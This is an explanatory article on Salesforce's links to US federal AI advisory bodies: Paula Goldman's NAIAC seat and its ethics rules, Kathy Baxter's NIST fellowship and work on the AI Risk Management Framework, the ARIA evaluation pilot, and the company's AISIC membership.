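# Salesforce in US Federal AI Advisory Work: NAIAC, NIST and the AI Safety Institute Consortium

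## What were these three roles, and what power did each carry?

Salesforce is an American company that sells software, including AI features, to other businesses. Between 2022 and 2024, it had three connections to federal work on AI policy. Its ethics chief, Paula Goldman, sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the President. Kathy Baxter, its responsible-AI architect, was a visiting fellow at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and voluntary standards. The company joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), a group of more than 200 organisations that NIST brought together to work with its new US AI Safety Institute. None of these roles included the power to make rules or require officials to follow advice. They differed in whom the participant acted for and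 which law applied.

Goldman and Baxter both worked on AI ethics inside the company. Its Office of Ethical and Humane Use guides how Salesforce develops and deploys AI, internally and with customers, according to Salesforce (2024). Goldman was the first Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer, and Salesforce's *Paula Goldman, EVP, Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer* also lists her as an executive vice president of product. She came from the investment firm Omidyar Network. Baxter, who previously did user research at Google, eBay and Oracle, develops responsible-AI practices and teaches them to employees, customers and the wider industry, according to Salesforce's *Kathy Baxter, Principal Architect, Responsible AI & Tech*.

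The main dates are these:

- 14 April 2022: the Commerce Department announces the first 27 members of NAIAC, Goldman among them. They meet for the first time on 4 May.
- Around mid-2022: Baxter starts at NIST. The date is an inference from her interview with Tech Brew (2024) in July 2024, when she was finishing her second year as a fellow.
- 2 November 2023: NIST invites organisations to join AISIC, three days after President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
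- 8 February 2024: Salesforce announces that NIST has selected it for AISIC.
- 1 November 2024: by this date Salesforce's biography of Baxter lists the fellowship as a past post, although in July she had expected to spend a third year at NIST.

### Goldman's seat on NAIAC

Congress ordered the creation of NAIAC in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which set up a federal programme to coordinate AI research, prepare the workforce and promote trustworthy AI. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* lists thirteen subjects for the committee to advise on, including American competitiveness, the state of the science, legal accountability, and whether the programme deals adequately with ethical and safety issues. The committee must report its findings to the President and specified congressional committees at least once every three years.

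Under the Department of Commerce's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, signed in September 2021, NAIAC functions "solely as an advisory body". A NIST employee, the designated federal officer, approves or calls every meeting, approves the agenda, attends, and may adjourn the meeting if the public interest requires it. Subcommittees may not send advice directly to the President, the Commerce Secretary or NIST, and the full committee must deliberate on their recommendations and adopt them first. The department estimated the committee's yearly cost at about $300,000, plus the time of one and a half staff.

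This procedure limited what any one member could do. Working groups gathered evidence and drafted text, and the committee then issued its reports, recommendations and other documents as a body. Members could add signed statements to the annual report, but these carried only the authority of the members who signed them.

The Commerce Department called for nominations to NAIAC in September 2021 and had received 487 by the 25 October deadline, according to the committee's first annual report (NAIAC, 2023). The Commerce Secretary appointed 27 people to three-year terms without pay, though members could claim travel expenses. Officials vetted the nominees for security risks and conflicts of interest. By law, the Secretary had to seek a range of expertise from universities, companies, non-profits, civil society and federal laboratories, and to consider recommendations from Congress and industry,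 among others.

Twelve of the 27 people listed in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* worked for technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services. One entry is "Paula Goldman, Salesforce", but Goldman held her seat as an individual, not on the company's behalf. The committee's own report describes the members as experts "selected in their individual capacity", and notes that its text does not necessarily reflect the complete opinion of each member or of the members' organisations. The charter also gave employers no right to name a successor if a member left.

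The White House had no duty to follow the advice. When the first annual report came out in June 2023, NIST spokesman Rich Press said that once the President and the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office for AI, receive the recommendations, "it is up to them to determine how they might be applied" (Nextgov, *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right*).

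### The ethics rules for NAIAC members

Outside experts appointed by the Secretary for their own knowledge serve as special government employees. They work for the government temporarily, for no more than 130 days in any 365, and are subject to federal ethics rules. The charter also allows for representatives, who speak for a particular interest such as an industry or a labour union. The Department of Commerce's *Ethics Briefing for Special Government Employees* (2025) explains that special government employees exercise their own best judgement on behalf of the government, while representatives should "represent a particular bias" and are not covered by the conflict-of-interest rules. A later version of the briefing keeps this distinction (Department of Commerce, 2026).

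NAIAC's 2023 report states that the department asked every member to serve as a special government employee. The report attributes this requirement to the statute, but the statute contains no such provision and the charter permits other kinds of member, so the department evidently chose the stricter status. Ethics law therefore applied to Goldman as an individual serving the government, even though she was unpaid, and even on days when she did no committee work.

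Members must disclose their finances before they deliberate. A special government employee files a report every year. Before any deliberative meeting, that report must be certified and the employee must complete a live ethics training session. The Department of Commerce's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024) identifies the form as confidential, so ethics officials can check a member's holdings against the committee's agenda, but the public cannot.

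The Federal Register's *Call for Nominations To Serve on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021) barred registered federal lobbyists from serving in an individual capacity, and each candidate certified that he or she was neither a registered lobbyist nor a foreign agent. The ban did not cover a senior executive who talked to officials about policy without being a registered lobbyist.

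A criminal statute requires members to recuse themselves from any "particular matter" that would have a direct and predictable effect on their own finances, or on those of a spouse, a minor child or an employer. A matter is "particular" if it focuses on specific people or organisations, or on an identifiable class of them, such as one industry. The rule does not cover broad policy that concerns a large and diverse group of people. Where the rule applies, the member must stay out of both the deliberation and the vote unless an exception covers the case or the government grants a written waiver.

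For someone in Goldman's position the important exception is the one for industry-wide matters. A member of an advisory committee may take part in a matter that affects a whole class, such as all companies that sell AI software, if the only conflict comes from the member's job. The exception has limits:

- It does not apply if the matter would affect the employer in a special or distinct way.
- It does not cover shares or other financial interests in the employer.
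- The member must be an actual employee, so some consultants cannot use it.

The rules bar a Salesforce executive from taking part in committee advice on a federal contract with Salesforce, or on a measure that would single the company out. They generally let her help write advice on how the government should treat AI companies as a group. One example is NAIAC's 2023 recommendation that the government encourage private companies to adopt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The recusal rule doesn't apply if that recommendation counts as broad policy. If it counts as an industry matter, the exception for employees lets her take part unless she owns Salesforce shares whose value the advice would directly and predictably affect, in which case she would need another exemption or a waiver.

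This is a real gap if the worry is that companies influence the general direction of policy, since that influence seldom takes the form of advice about one firm. But it is hard to see how a committee with a dozen members from technology companies could have discussed AI policy without some such allowance. The department's lawyers acknowledge in their briefing that special government employees usually have outside jobs in the fields where the government wants their help.

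Members also could not represent an employer before the government on a contract, grant or similar matter with named parties if they had worked on that matter for the committee. They could list the appointment in a biography, but could not use it for private gain or to suggest that the government endorsed something. If they mentioned NAIAC in a public statement of their own, they had to say that the views were theirs alone.

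### Baxter's fellowship at NIST

The U.S. Code describes NIST's AI work as covering measurement science, guidelines and voluntary consensus standards, which are technical specifications that interested parties agree on and nobody has to follow. NIST does not regulate companies. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) "for voluntary use", to help organisations find and handle the risks of AI systems. Such a document gains force only when someone with authority adopts it. NAIAC (2024), for example, counted adoption of the framework across federal agencies among the measures in Executive Order 14110.

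A visiting fellow helps with this work inside NIST. According to NIST's *AI Visiting Fellows* (2018), fellows are nationally recognised leaders in AI who share their knowledge to advance NIST's goals. They provide technical support, take part in workshops and meetings, and help with development work on NIST's AI research projects. The description gives them no authority to approve a publication or set policy. It also does not state who pays them or directs their work, which matters when a fellow has an employer in the industry.

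Baxter kept her job at Salesforce during the fellowship. In the Tech Brew interview, she said she was working more and more with the company's government affairs team to engage policymakers, and gave the fellowship as an example. Her remark suggests that she saw the fellowship as part of her job, though it does not establish that Salesforce directed her work at NIST. It also makes the separation between individual and company less clear in her case than in Goldman's, where the charter specifies it.

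### Salesforce's membership of AISIC

AISIC was open to organisations, so Salesforce took part in its own name. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a Federal Register notice, describes the procedure. An organisation first sent a letter of interest stating the role it would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, services or data it would use. NIST would select participants from those that had sent complete letters, first come, first served. Those selected had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and outside partners. NIST could offer a different agreement to organisations legally barred from signing one.

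More than 600 organisations showed interest and NIST chose about 200, according to *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* (Crouse, 2024). Salesforce accurately described itself as having been "selected", but the word doesn't mean much here because the notice contains no scoring system and doesn't rank applicants by the quality of their safety work. It requires members to be able to contribute expertise, data, models, infrastructure, or space for meetings and visiting researchers.

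In return, members could take part in joint work on guidelines, testing methods and benchmarks for AI systems, but they did not control the results. NIST warned that it could not guarantee it would use every submission or every product a member proposed. Unlike the NAIAC charter, the notice has no rules on financial disclosure or recusal, so a company in the consortium could openly pursue its own interests.

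### How the roles compare

| Role | Who held it | For whom they acted | What they could produce | Did anyone have to act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of NAIAC | Paula Goldman | Herself, as a special government employee | Drafts and votes towards advice from the whole committee; signed personal statements | No. The President and the White House AI office decided what to use |
| Visiting fellow at NIST | Kathy Baxter | NIST's research goals, while she also worked for Salesforce | Technical help with NIST projects and voluntary guidance | No. NIST decided what to publish, and its guidance was voluntary |
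| Member of AISIC | Salesforce | The company | Expertise, data, models and other help for joint research and guidelines | No. NIST did not promise to use members' contributions |

Only NAIAC was legally an advisory committee. Congress required the Commerce Department to charter it under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs how groups of outsiders advise the executive branch. The public could generally attend its meetings and, subject to freedom of information law, inspect its records. Members with a conflict of interest did not count towards the quorum on that matter. Outsiders could also send comments, and NAIAC had received 51 by March 2023. NIST promised that AISIC's work would be "open and transparent", but it relied on the law on cooperative research agreements and its own statutory powers, neither of which imposed the advisory committee rules.

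Salesforce blurred these distinctions in its February 2024 announcement, which Goldman wrote with her colleague Sabastian Niles. The announcement described Salesforce "team members" as already "partnering with NIST" through the AI RMF and NAIAC. This is imprecise about NAIAC, where Goldman served as an individual. The committee advised the President and the White House AI office, and NIST provided administrative support.

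## What did Paula Goldman contribute to the National AI Advisory Committee?

NAIAC credits Paula Goldman with one short statement, published in May 2023, and lists her as one of six contributors to a document on AI safety a year later. Its documents also show that she was on three working groups and led the questions to a panel at one public meeting. Her part in the committee's other work is harder to establish, because NAIAC did not always record who drafted its documents.

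### Her statement on generative AI

Goldman was one of ten members, out of the 26 then serving, who signed personal statements in NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023). She wrote hers about generative AI, software that produces new text, images or other content. She argued that it affected every subject in the report, from national security to jobs, and that governments and businesses needed to create guardrails for it together. She thought privacy, accuracy, intellectual property and the effect on workplaces all needed both policy and technical solutions.

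Her main point was that technology and democratic decision-making usually move on very different timelines, and that generative AI was advancing faster than anything before it. She wanted to bring the two "closer together", and hoped that NAIAC would publish what it learned as it went.

Goldman proposed no particular rule and did not say who should enforce the guardrails. The committee did speed up afterwards. It held three public meetings in its first year, but in its second it met in public nearly every month and issued short documents on single topics, according to NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024). However, in the closing chapter of its Year 1 report, the committee had already promised to look for faster ways of working, so Goldman was probably describing a plan that the committee shared.

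### The first-year report

In the first year, each member served on two of NAIAC's five working groups. Goldman joined Leadership in Trustworthy AI, which studied how to assess and govern AI systems in government and business, and U.S. Leadership and Competitiveness, which studied how the government should organise its own AI work. Victoria Espinel, head of the software trade association BSA, chaired the eleven-member group on trustworthy AI. Yll Bajraktari, head of the Special Competitive Studies Project, chaired the nine-member group on competitiveness.

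The resulting report has 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions under four themes:

| Theme | Objectives | Actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | 5 | 10 | Support adoption of the AI RMF; create a council to coordinate technology policy; fund civil rights enforcement |
| Research and development | 3 | 3 | Fund research on AI's social effects; set up an observatory to measure progress in AI; build a shared national research resource |
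| Workforce | 2 | 6 | Modernise labour market data; train civil servants; change immigration policy to attract technical talent |
| International cooperation | 4 | 5 | Promote the AI RMF abroad; create a multilateral research institute with at least $60 million over five years |

The actions on trustworthy AI are closest to the subjects of Goldman's two groups. For example, the committee wanted at least three federal agencies to try the AI RMF and report what they had learned within a year. But NAIAC presented all 24 actions as the consensus of the full committee, and the report does not attribute any of them to Goldman.

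### The AI safety findings

By February 2024 the committee had reorganised, and Goldman belonged to its Safety, Trust and Rights working group. On 22 February, the group held a panel on how much developers should disclose about their AI training data. NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) record that Goldman thanked the four speakers and invited questions. One speaker, from the AI company Hugging Face, proposed minimum disclosure standards. Two speakers from the health sector warned that openness about data could conflict with privacy. The minutes attribute the questions to "members" in general, so they don't show Goldman's own view.

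The group's work on AI safety led to a more substantial document, NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), published in May and based on two expert panels held on 5 March. Seven speakers discussed what "AI safety" should cover, and eight discussed how to test for it and what organisations should do. The speakers included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, and Chris Inglis, the first US National Cyber Director.

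NAIAC found that AI safety covers both technical faults and the social setting in which people use a system. A self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians with darker skin has a technical fault, but a language model that writes a phishing email for a criminal may be working without error. The committee cited the Chernobyl disaster and the 1907 Quebec Bridge collapse as failures in which organisations and human decisions mattered as well as engineering. It wanted "AI safety" to include bias and discrimination alongside the risk of AI contributing to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear catastrophes.

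The committee also found that the field needed more empirical research. It cited a Georgetown University estimate that safety made up only two percent of AI research. Even red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, lacked agreed best practices and standards for reporting results. In May 2024, the committee considered the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative".

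The third finding was that safety work needed a wider range of methods. NAIAC reported that 86% of evaluations of generative AI tested what a system could do, rather than how people interacted with it or how it affected society. The committee took this figure from a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues and from the testimony of William Isaac of Google DeepMind. The figure shows what evaluators focused on, but it is a poor measure of how thorough each evaluation was. The committee suggested adding tests with human users, reviews of companies' safety practices, and studies of a system's impact before and after release.

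Two recommendations followed:

- The US AI Safety Institute should treat safety as a broad field. Its evaluation standards should cover near-term and long-term risks, simple automated decision systems as well as the most advanced models, and social effects as well as technical flaws.
- The federal government should fund research on measuring AI risks through NIST, the institute, the National Science Foundation and other agencies. Meanwhile it should use the safety practices it already had, such as impact assessments and red-teaming.

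The document asks for "substantial funding" but gives no amount.

NAIAC lists the six contributors alphabetically: Goldman, Janet Haven, Daniel Ho, Ashley Llorens, Christina Montgomery and Liz O'Sullivan. A quorum of the committee then approved the text. The list is good evidence that Goldman worked on the document, but not of which parts she wrote or argued for. Haven, Ho and Montgomery chaired the group. Haven and O'Sullivan had also pressed since 2023 for more attention to AI's effects on society, so the broad definition of safety may have come more from them than from Goldman.

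### The generative AI working group

According to her biographies, Goldman chaired NAIAC's Generative AI working group. The committee did plan a group with a similar name. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*, from June 2023, lists "Generative and NextGen AI: Safety and Assurance" among nine new areas of focus but names no chairs. By February 2024 the committee had five groups, none specifically for generative AI, and the Year 2 report lists Goldman as an ordinary member of Safety, Trust and Rights. She could have chaired the earlier group in the months between, but these records do not confirm it.

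NAIAC published at least two documents on generative AI in that period. In August 2023 it released an FAQ on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many AI products run on. The Year 2 report describes the FAQ as a guide to the technology's capabilities, uses, risks and existing guardrails, and credits no individual authors.

The other document, "Generative AI Away from the Frontier", followed in October. In NAIAC's *Recommendations* (2023), the committee turned to off-frontier systems, its term for generative AI that is not among the most advanced of its time. Several technology companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, but these covered only models more powerful overall than the frontier of the day. Systems already in wide use fell outside them. The committee identified three risks:

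- People could obtain dangerous information, such as techniques for making chemical weapons or a new computer virus.
- They could obtain private information, such as a home address or a company's trade secrets.
- Systems could rapidly generate harmful content, either because someone wanted disinformation or because the system produced false statements by mistake.

NAIAC stressed that the scale of these risks was largely unknown, for reasons that depended on the kind of access people had. A company that keeps control of a system may learn about the risks from its own tests, but outsiders seldom see the results. The committee recommended that the administration encourage companies to extend their voluntary commitments to these systems where the risks justified it, especially the commitments to independent testing and sharing information about risks.

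Anyone can modify an open-source system, and possibly remove its guardrails, so a test of one version may be of little use in judging the next. The companies with the most testing experience face legal and technical obstacles to working with these systems, while universities and civil society groups have easier access but less experience. NAIAC therefore recommended that NIST work with all of them to develop test environments, measurement methods and tools. It also wanted policymakers to weigh the risks of open systems against their benefits, such as letting small companies use AI without building their own systems.

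The document lists no authors. Its subject matches the focus of the group Goldman reportedly chaired, but that is not enough evidence to attribute the recommendations to her.

### The objection from four members

Haven, O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale criticised the committee's priorities in a joint statement in the Year 1 report. They welcomed many of the recommendations, but wanted the United States to put "civil and human rights over corporate concerns". They thought the committee should have built its work on a framework of rights, like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that the White House had published in October 2022. The report cited the Blueprint, but they considered a citation insufficient.

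They argued in part that AI companies had gained so much power, through their money, data, computing capacity and talent, that executive orders and agency action would not be enough. They called on Congress to pass laws, starting with basic data privacy, and asked for public-interest audits, protections for low-wage workers and much more public debate. Haven's research institute, Data & Society, republished the text as its *Member Perspective*. The four did not name Goldman or Salesforce, but their criticism applied to a committee on which many members worked for technology companies.

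The ethics rules do not resolve this objection, because they cover members' finances and the four were concerned with the committee's priorities. The consensus process gave them some protection, since company executives could not issue advice without the rest of the committee. It also worked against them, because 26 people are unlikely to agree on a strong position on corporate power.

The committee's later work partly met their demands. In June 2023 it heard from trade unions and civil rights groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League. The same four members then made up a working group on rights-respecting AI. That September they set out how agencies could use the AI RMF to protect rights (Haven, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal*). Their paper carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the full committee, but in October NAIAC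 adopted a recommendation with the same title. It advised agencies to ensure that AI could not be used to violate civil rights, to define algorithmic discrimination within their own fields, and to develop technical capacity to act against it.

Haven later co-chaired the group Goldman served in. These changes show that the objectors could shape the committee's advice, though NAIAC could not pass the legislation they wanted.

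The minutes of the committee's meeting on 22 February 2024 record no recusal by Goldman. They list her as attending online, but as "Not present" when the committee voted on four documents from its law enforcement subcommittee. The minutes distinguish recusal from absence, because they record that Llorens, of Microsoft, recused from one of those votes and Ayanna Howard, of Ohio State University, from another. They cover only one meeting, so they don't show whether Goldman recused herself at any others during her term.

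### Did the White House follow NAIAC's advice?

By its own count, NAIAC had produced 18 recommendation documents, six sets of findings, two statements and two annual reports by May 2024. Besides the work already described, it had proposed a pilot system for reporting harm from AI after release, a national AI literacy campaign and a rapid response team for AI safety. It had also advised federal law enforcement agencies to disclose more about the AI they use.

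The committee's summary of its impact states that Executive Order 14110 "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations". To support this, the Year 2 report pairs nine items from the Year 1 report with passages from the order or related White House policy. Some of the matches are close. NAIAC had proposed senior AI officers in federal agencies, and the order required each agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer. NAIAC had also proposed a council to coordinate technology policy, and the order created a White House AI Council.

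Other pairs are weaker. The report matches NAIAC's wish for an international coalition on AI and climate with an instruction to the Department of Energy to expand partnerships on computing and AI models. The committee had also endorsed a plan for a national AI research resource, but a separate task force wrote that plan, and the order refers to the task force's recommendations. In another pair, the advice comes from the four members' objection, which the full committee had not adopted.

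The pairs show that NAIAC and the White House agreed on many points, and the committee declared that it "strongly supports" the order when it was released (NAIAC's *Statement* (2023)). This agreement does not show that the White House acted because of NAIAC, since both drew on ideas already in circulation. Influence is possible because the order came out five months after the Year 1 report, but establishing it would take evidence from the people who drafted the order.

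NAIAC recommended in December 2023 that the government implement a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and the Year 2 report says the White House has since done so. But NIST had already launched the institute in November, so the recommendation could not have caused its creation, though it could have affected how the institute developed.

Better evidence of influence may come from Congress. NAIAC reports that the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2024, cited the committee's work as a foundation. That credit belongs to the committee as a whole, and these documents don't show how much of it is due to Goldman.

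### What happened to NAIAC after January 2025

Goldman's term was due to end in April 2025. NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), a copy of its web page from that January, gives the same end date for nearly all the original members still serving. Four newer members, appointed in September 2024, had terms until September 2027.

The committee had begun to prepare for a new administration before the election. Its October meeting agenda included a draft "Transition Report", according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) Hybrid Meeting, October 10, 2024* (2024). NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists the committee's published work as of 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump took office, and includes no report of that name. The newest items are two records of proceedings from October 2024, one on AI and workers and one on civil society and human rights.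 The last formal recommendation, from September 2024, is on field testing of AI tools for police.

Congress created NAIAC by statute, so the change of president did not abolish it. But the law requires at least nine members, and only four had terms running beyond April 2025. Unless the Commerce Secretary extended the old terms or appointed new people, the committee has had fewer than nine members since then.

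In January 2025, President Trump also signed Executive Order 14177, which re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council includes experts from outside government, and the order made Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto one of its two chairs.

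## What did Kathy Baxter work on at NIST?

Kathy Baxter worked on the AI RMF, NIST's voluntary guidance on managing AI risks, from the last months of its drafting in 2022 until at least July 2024. By her own account, she pressed NIST to make the guidance usable for companies. She then planned to spend a year on ARIA, a NIST programme that tests how AI systems in use affect people, but public sources don't show whether she did. NIST's workshop papers confirm that she was a fellow and list her as the moderator of one panel.

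### When the fellowship began and ended

Baxter contributed to the framework before she had any post at NIST. In March 2022 she was on a panel about human values in AI design at the second of three public workshops, and NIST listed her only as a Salesforce employee. By the third workshop, in October 2022, NIST listed her as "Salesforce and NIST AI Visiting Fellow", so the fellowship began between the two events, probably in the later part of that period. EqualAI's *Kathy Baxter, Principal Architect of Ethical AI Practice for Salesforce* (2022), a late-July announcement that she had joined the non-profit's board, mentions several other posts she held and her part in a working group on the framework, but no fellowship.

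Baxter told Tech Brew, in *Salesforce's principal AI ethicist on the state of AI regulation worldwide*, that she read a draft during a public comment period and thought it "isn't usable". She told NIST that if a highly motivated expert could not use it, people with less motivation and expertise had no chance. By her account, NIST had nobody from industry involved, so she became its first fellow from outside academia. She worked unpaid, and NIST had to create a new job code for her. She kept her job at Salesforce, so the company in effect paid for any NIST work she did in office hours.

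The fellowship's end date is less clear. In July 2024 Baxter expected a third year, but by November Salesforce described it as over. Undated biographies from Stanford Law School and the World Economic Forum also describe it as past. She may not have started the third year, or may have left partway through it.

### How the AI RMF works

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which also created NAIAC, Congress ordered NIST to write the framework. Elham Tabassi, who led the work at NIST, told TIME that many organisations already had principles for ethical AI and that she wanted to move from principles to practice.

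NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, with harmful bias kept under control

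NIST treats the first of these as the basis for the others. A system that often gives wrong answers is not trustworthy, even if it protects privacy well.

The framework then divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" applies across the whole organisation, while "map", "measure" and "manage" can apply to a single system. In the example below, which is invented and doesn't come from NIST or Salesforce, a company wants to use a tool that drafts sales emails from customer records.

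| Function | What the organisation does | The sales email tool |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and decides who is responsible | The company names a manager who answers for the tool and can switch it off. It decides how many errors it will accept. |
| Map | Works out how people will use the system, whom it affects and what could go wrong | Sales staff use the tool, but customers receive the emails. A draft could invent a discount, reveal another customer's details or treat some groups of customers worse. |
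| Measure | Tests for the risks it has identified | Staff check a sample of drafts for false claims and private data, and compare drafts for different groups. They also test whether salespeople notice the errors. |
| Manage | Decides which risks to deal with first, acts on them and keeps watching | The company blocks the tool from sensitive records and requires a person to approve any email that mentions a price. It withdraws the tool if errors exceed the limit. |

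NIST lets each organisation set the limit because acceptable risk depends on the use. Tabassi's example was facial recognition, which carries much less risk when it unlocks a phone than when the police use it. Two companies could both say they follow the framework even if one accepts a false claim in every hundred emails and the other in every ten thousand.

NIST also warned that the developer of a system and the organisation that deploys it may see its risks differently. This applies to Salesforce, which sells AI features to businesses that use them on their own customers.

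### Her part in the framework

NIST had already published a concept paper and a first draft by the time Baxter became a fellow. It published the second and final draft in August 2022 and the finished framework in January 2023.

On 19 October 2022, Baxter moderated a panel on how organisations govern AI internally. The four panellists came from Twitter, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, according to the workshop programme (NIST (2022)). The programme's suggested reading for the panel includes six Salesforce items, three of them listed twice. This is the clearest sign in NIST's papers of Salesforce material entering the process, but it was background reading for one session, not text for the framework.

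In February 2023 Baxter said that she had given feedback on the framework and taken part in two of the three workshops (Greenberg, 2023, *Salesforce offers 5 guidelines to reduce AI bias*). The workshop papers support her claim about the workshops. She later told Tech Brew that the published version was "significantly more usable" than the draft she first read. She did not say which changes came from her feedback, and the framework has no acknowledgements section. NIST also took comments from many other people, some of whom may have made the same complaint.

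Most of her fellowship came after NIST published the framework. During that time NIST maintained the Playbook, an online companion to the framework, and planned to incorporate outside comments twice a year. It also wrote the Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024. A profile adapts the framework to a particular sector or technology. NIST had set up a public working group on generative AI in June 2023, after people asked whether the framework applied to ChatGPT.

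Baxter said she gave "a ton of feedback" on the generative AI update in 2024 but had not yet seen the second version. This suggests she reviewed a draft and did not help write the final text. She did not mention the Playbook in the interview.

### ARIA and its pilot

Measuring risk is one of the harder parts of the framework. NIST acknowledged in 2023 that tests in a laboratory may miss problems that appear in ordinary use. ARIA, which it launched in May 2024, is an attempt to deal with this by testing the same application at three levels. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes them:

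- Model testing checks whether the application can do what its developer claims, using a fixed set of prompts.
- Red-teaming puts the application under stress, with people trying to make it break its rules.
- Field testing looks at what happens when people use it in a normal way.

About 20 people, none of them full-time, contributed to ARIA at its launch, according to Technical.ly. NIST intends ARIA to inform future standards and help organisations understand how their systems behave, but the programme does not certify products (GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*).

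*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. NIST tested them in three harmless scenarios that stood in for more serious risks. In "TV Spoilers", the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, as a substitute for protecting private or dangerous information. In "Meal Planner", it had to suggest recipes that respected a person's diet, which represented the risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias. "Pathfinder" involved travel plans and tested whether the application would confidently state falsehoods.

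An application failed if it released forbidden information or withheld information it should have given. Without the second rule, a chatbot could have passed by refusing to answer. Red-teamers recorded how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Field testers answered questions about their experience, such as whether they would cook the meal or take the trip.

Seven annotators then had the difficult task of judging 508 conversations. In the first set of judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. In a smaller set that NIST (2025) calls "calibrated", they found violations in 49 cases and none in 218, a rate of about 18%.

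NIST combined the annotators' judgements with the testers' answers into a risk score from 0 to 10, where a higher score is worse. The report gives three examples, all of them for validity and reliability:

| Application and scenario | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
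| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the three applications, because each did a different task. The differences between levels are more informative. Application B looked fairly safe on the fixed prompts and did worst with ordinary users, while application C did the reverse, so a developer who ran only one kind of test would have misjudged either one. But the pilot was small, and the fixed test for Meal Planner had only eight prompts, so a few bad answers could have raised the score a lot. In each example, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels. This is a cautious way to combine them, but it hides good results on the other two.

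The pilot report has eight authors, and Baxter is not one of them. NIST's reference list doesn't name her as an author of the evaluation plan or a later design document either. She could have helped without being an author, but her July 2024 statement describes a plan and is not evidence that she did the work.

ARIA also ran a red-teaming exercise in October 2024 with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. About 40 researchers found 139 new ways to make leading AI systems misbehave, but the results stayed unpublished, reportedly because of political pressure (The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*).

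NIST published the main ARIA pilot report in November 2025, ten months into the new administration. In it, NIST says it is still developing the method, including ways to show how uncertain a score is. The report uses the definition of risk from version 1.0 of the AI RMF, so the framework was still the basis for NIST's work then. NIST expects to formally review the framework by 2028. Going into 2026, the AI RMF was established guidance, while ARIA was still experimental, with one published pilot.

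### What Salesforce took from the framework

Salesforce has since taught the framework to its customers. In a summary of its progress on voluntary commitments to the White House, it lists a quick-start guide to the AI RMF among the resources it has created for them. Its free training site also has a unit that applies the framework's four functions to a fictional bank, "SecureBank" (Salesforce's *Apply the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*). Baxter's job included educating customers about responsible AI, so she may well have contributed to this material, but the summary credits only the company.

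It is harder to say whether the framework changed how Salesforce builds its own products. A month after publication, Baxter told Greenberg that the framework's recommendations were similar to the company's existing principles. Salesforce divided them up a little differently, she said, but "all of the same concepts are there". If so, Salesforce had little need to change its principles, though the framework's procedures could still have affected how it worked.

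### Her views on standards and regulation

Baxter told Tech Brew that the United States still needed a federal data privacy law, which Salesforce also supported, because AI runs on data and "if you don't have data ethics, you can't have AI ethics". She called Executive Order 14110 a great first step.

Baxter's main concern was that every region was writing different rules. She wanted countries to identify the requirements they shared, which she put at about 80% of the total, and then list those specific to each place. A company could meet the shared requirements once and add the local ones where it did business. This would suit a multinational software company, but it could also help smaller firms that cannot afford a lawyer in every market.

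She was more guarded about SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety. She praised its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, for his boldness, but thought the wording needed to be more specific. She noted that the bill covered only models above a certain computing threshold, whereas most regulation was based on the risk of a particular use. She advised company boards to find out where their firms used AI for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

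Baxter doubted that anyone could set a simple safety threshold for AI. She told Greenberg that AI systems vary too much to be treated like a food additive, which a regulator can declare safe below a certain concentration, although people talk about AI that way. Her view is consistent with the AI RMF, which sets no threshold.

### Did a company help write its own guidance?

Baxter's fellowship raises a concern about conflict of interest. She was an employee of Salesforce, which sells AI, while she worked at NIST to make the agency's guidance for AI companies practical for industry. Companies may find guidance more practical when it requires less of them.

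NIST defends the framework as voluntary and drafted in the open. It issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on the concept paper and both drafts. The workshop speakers included people from the National Fair Housing Alliance, the research institute Data & Society, and several universities. Industry used the same channels. For example, the software trade association BSA sent NIST a chart that compared the first draft with BSA's own framework and marked what was missing.

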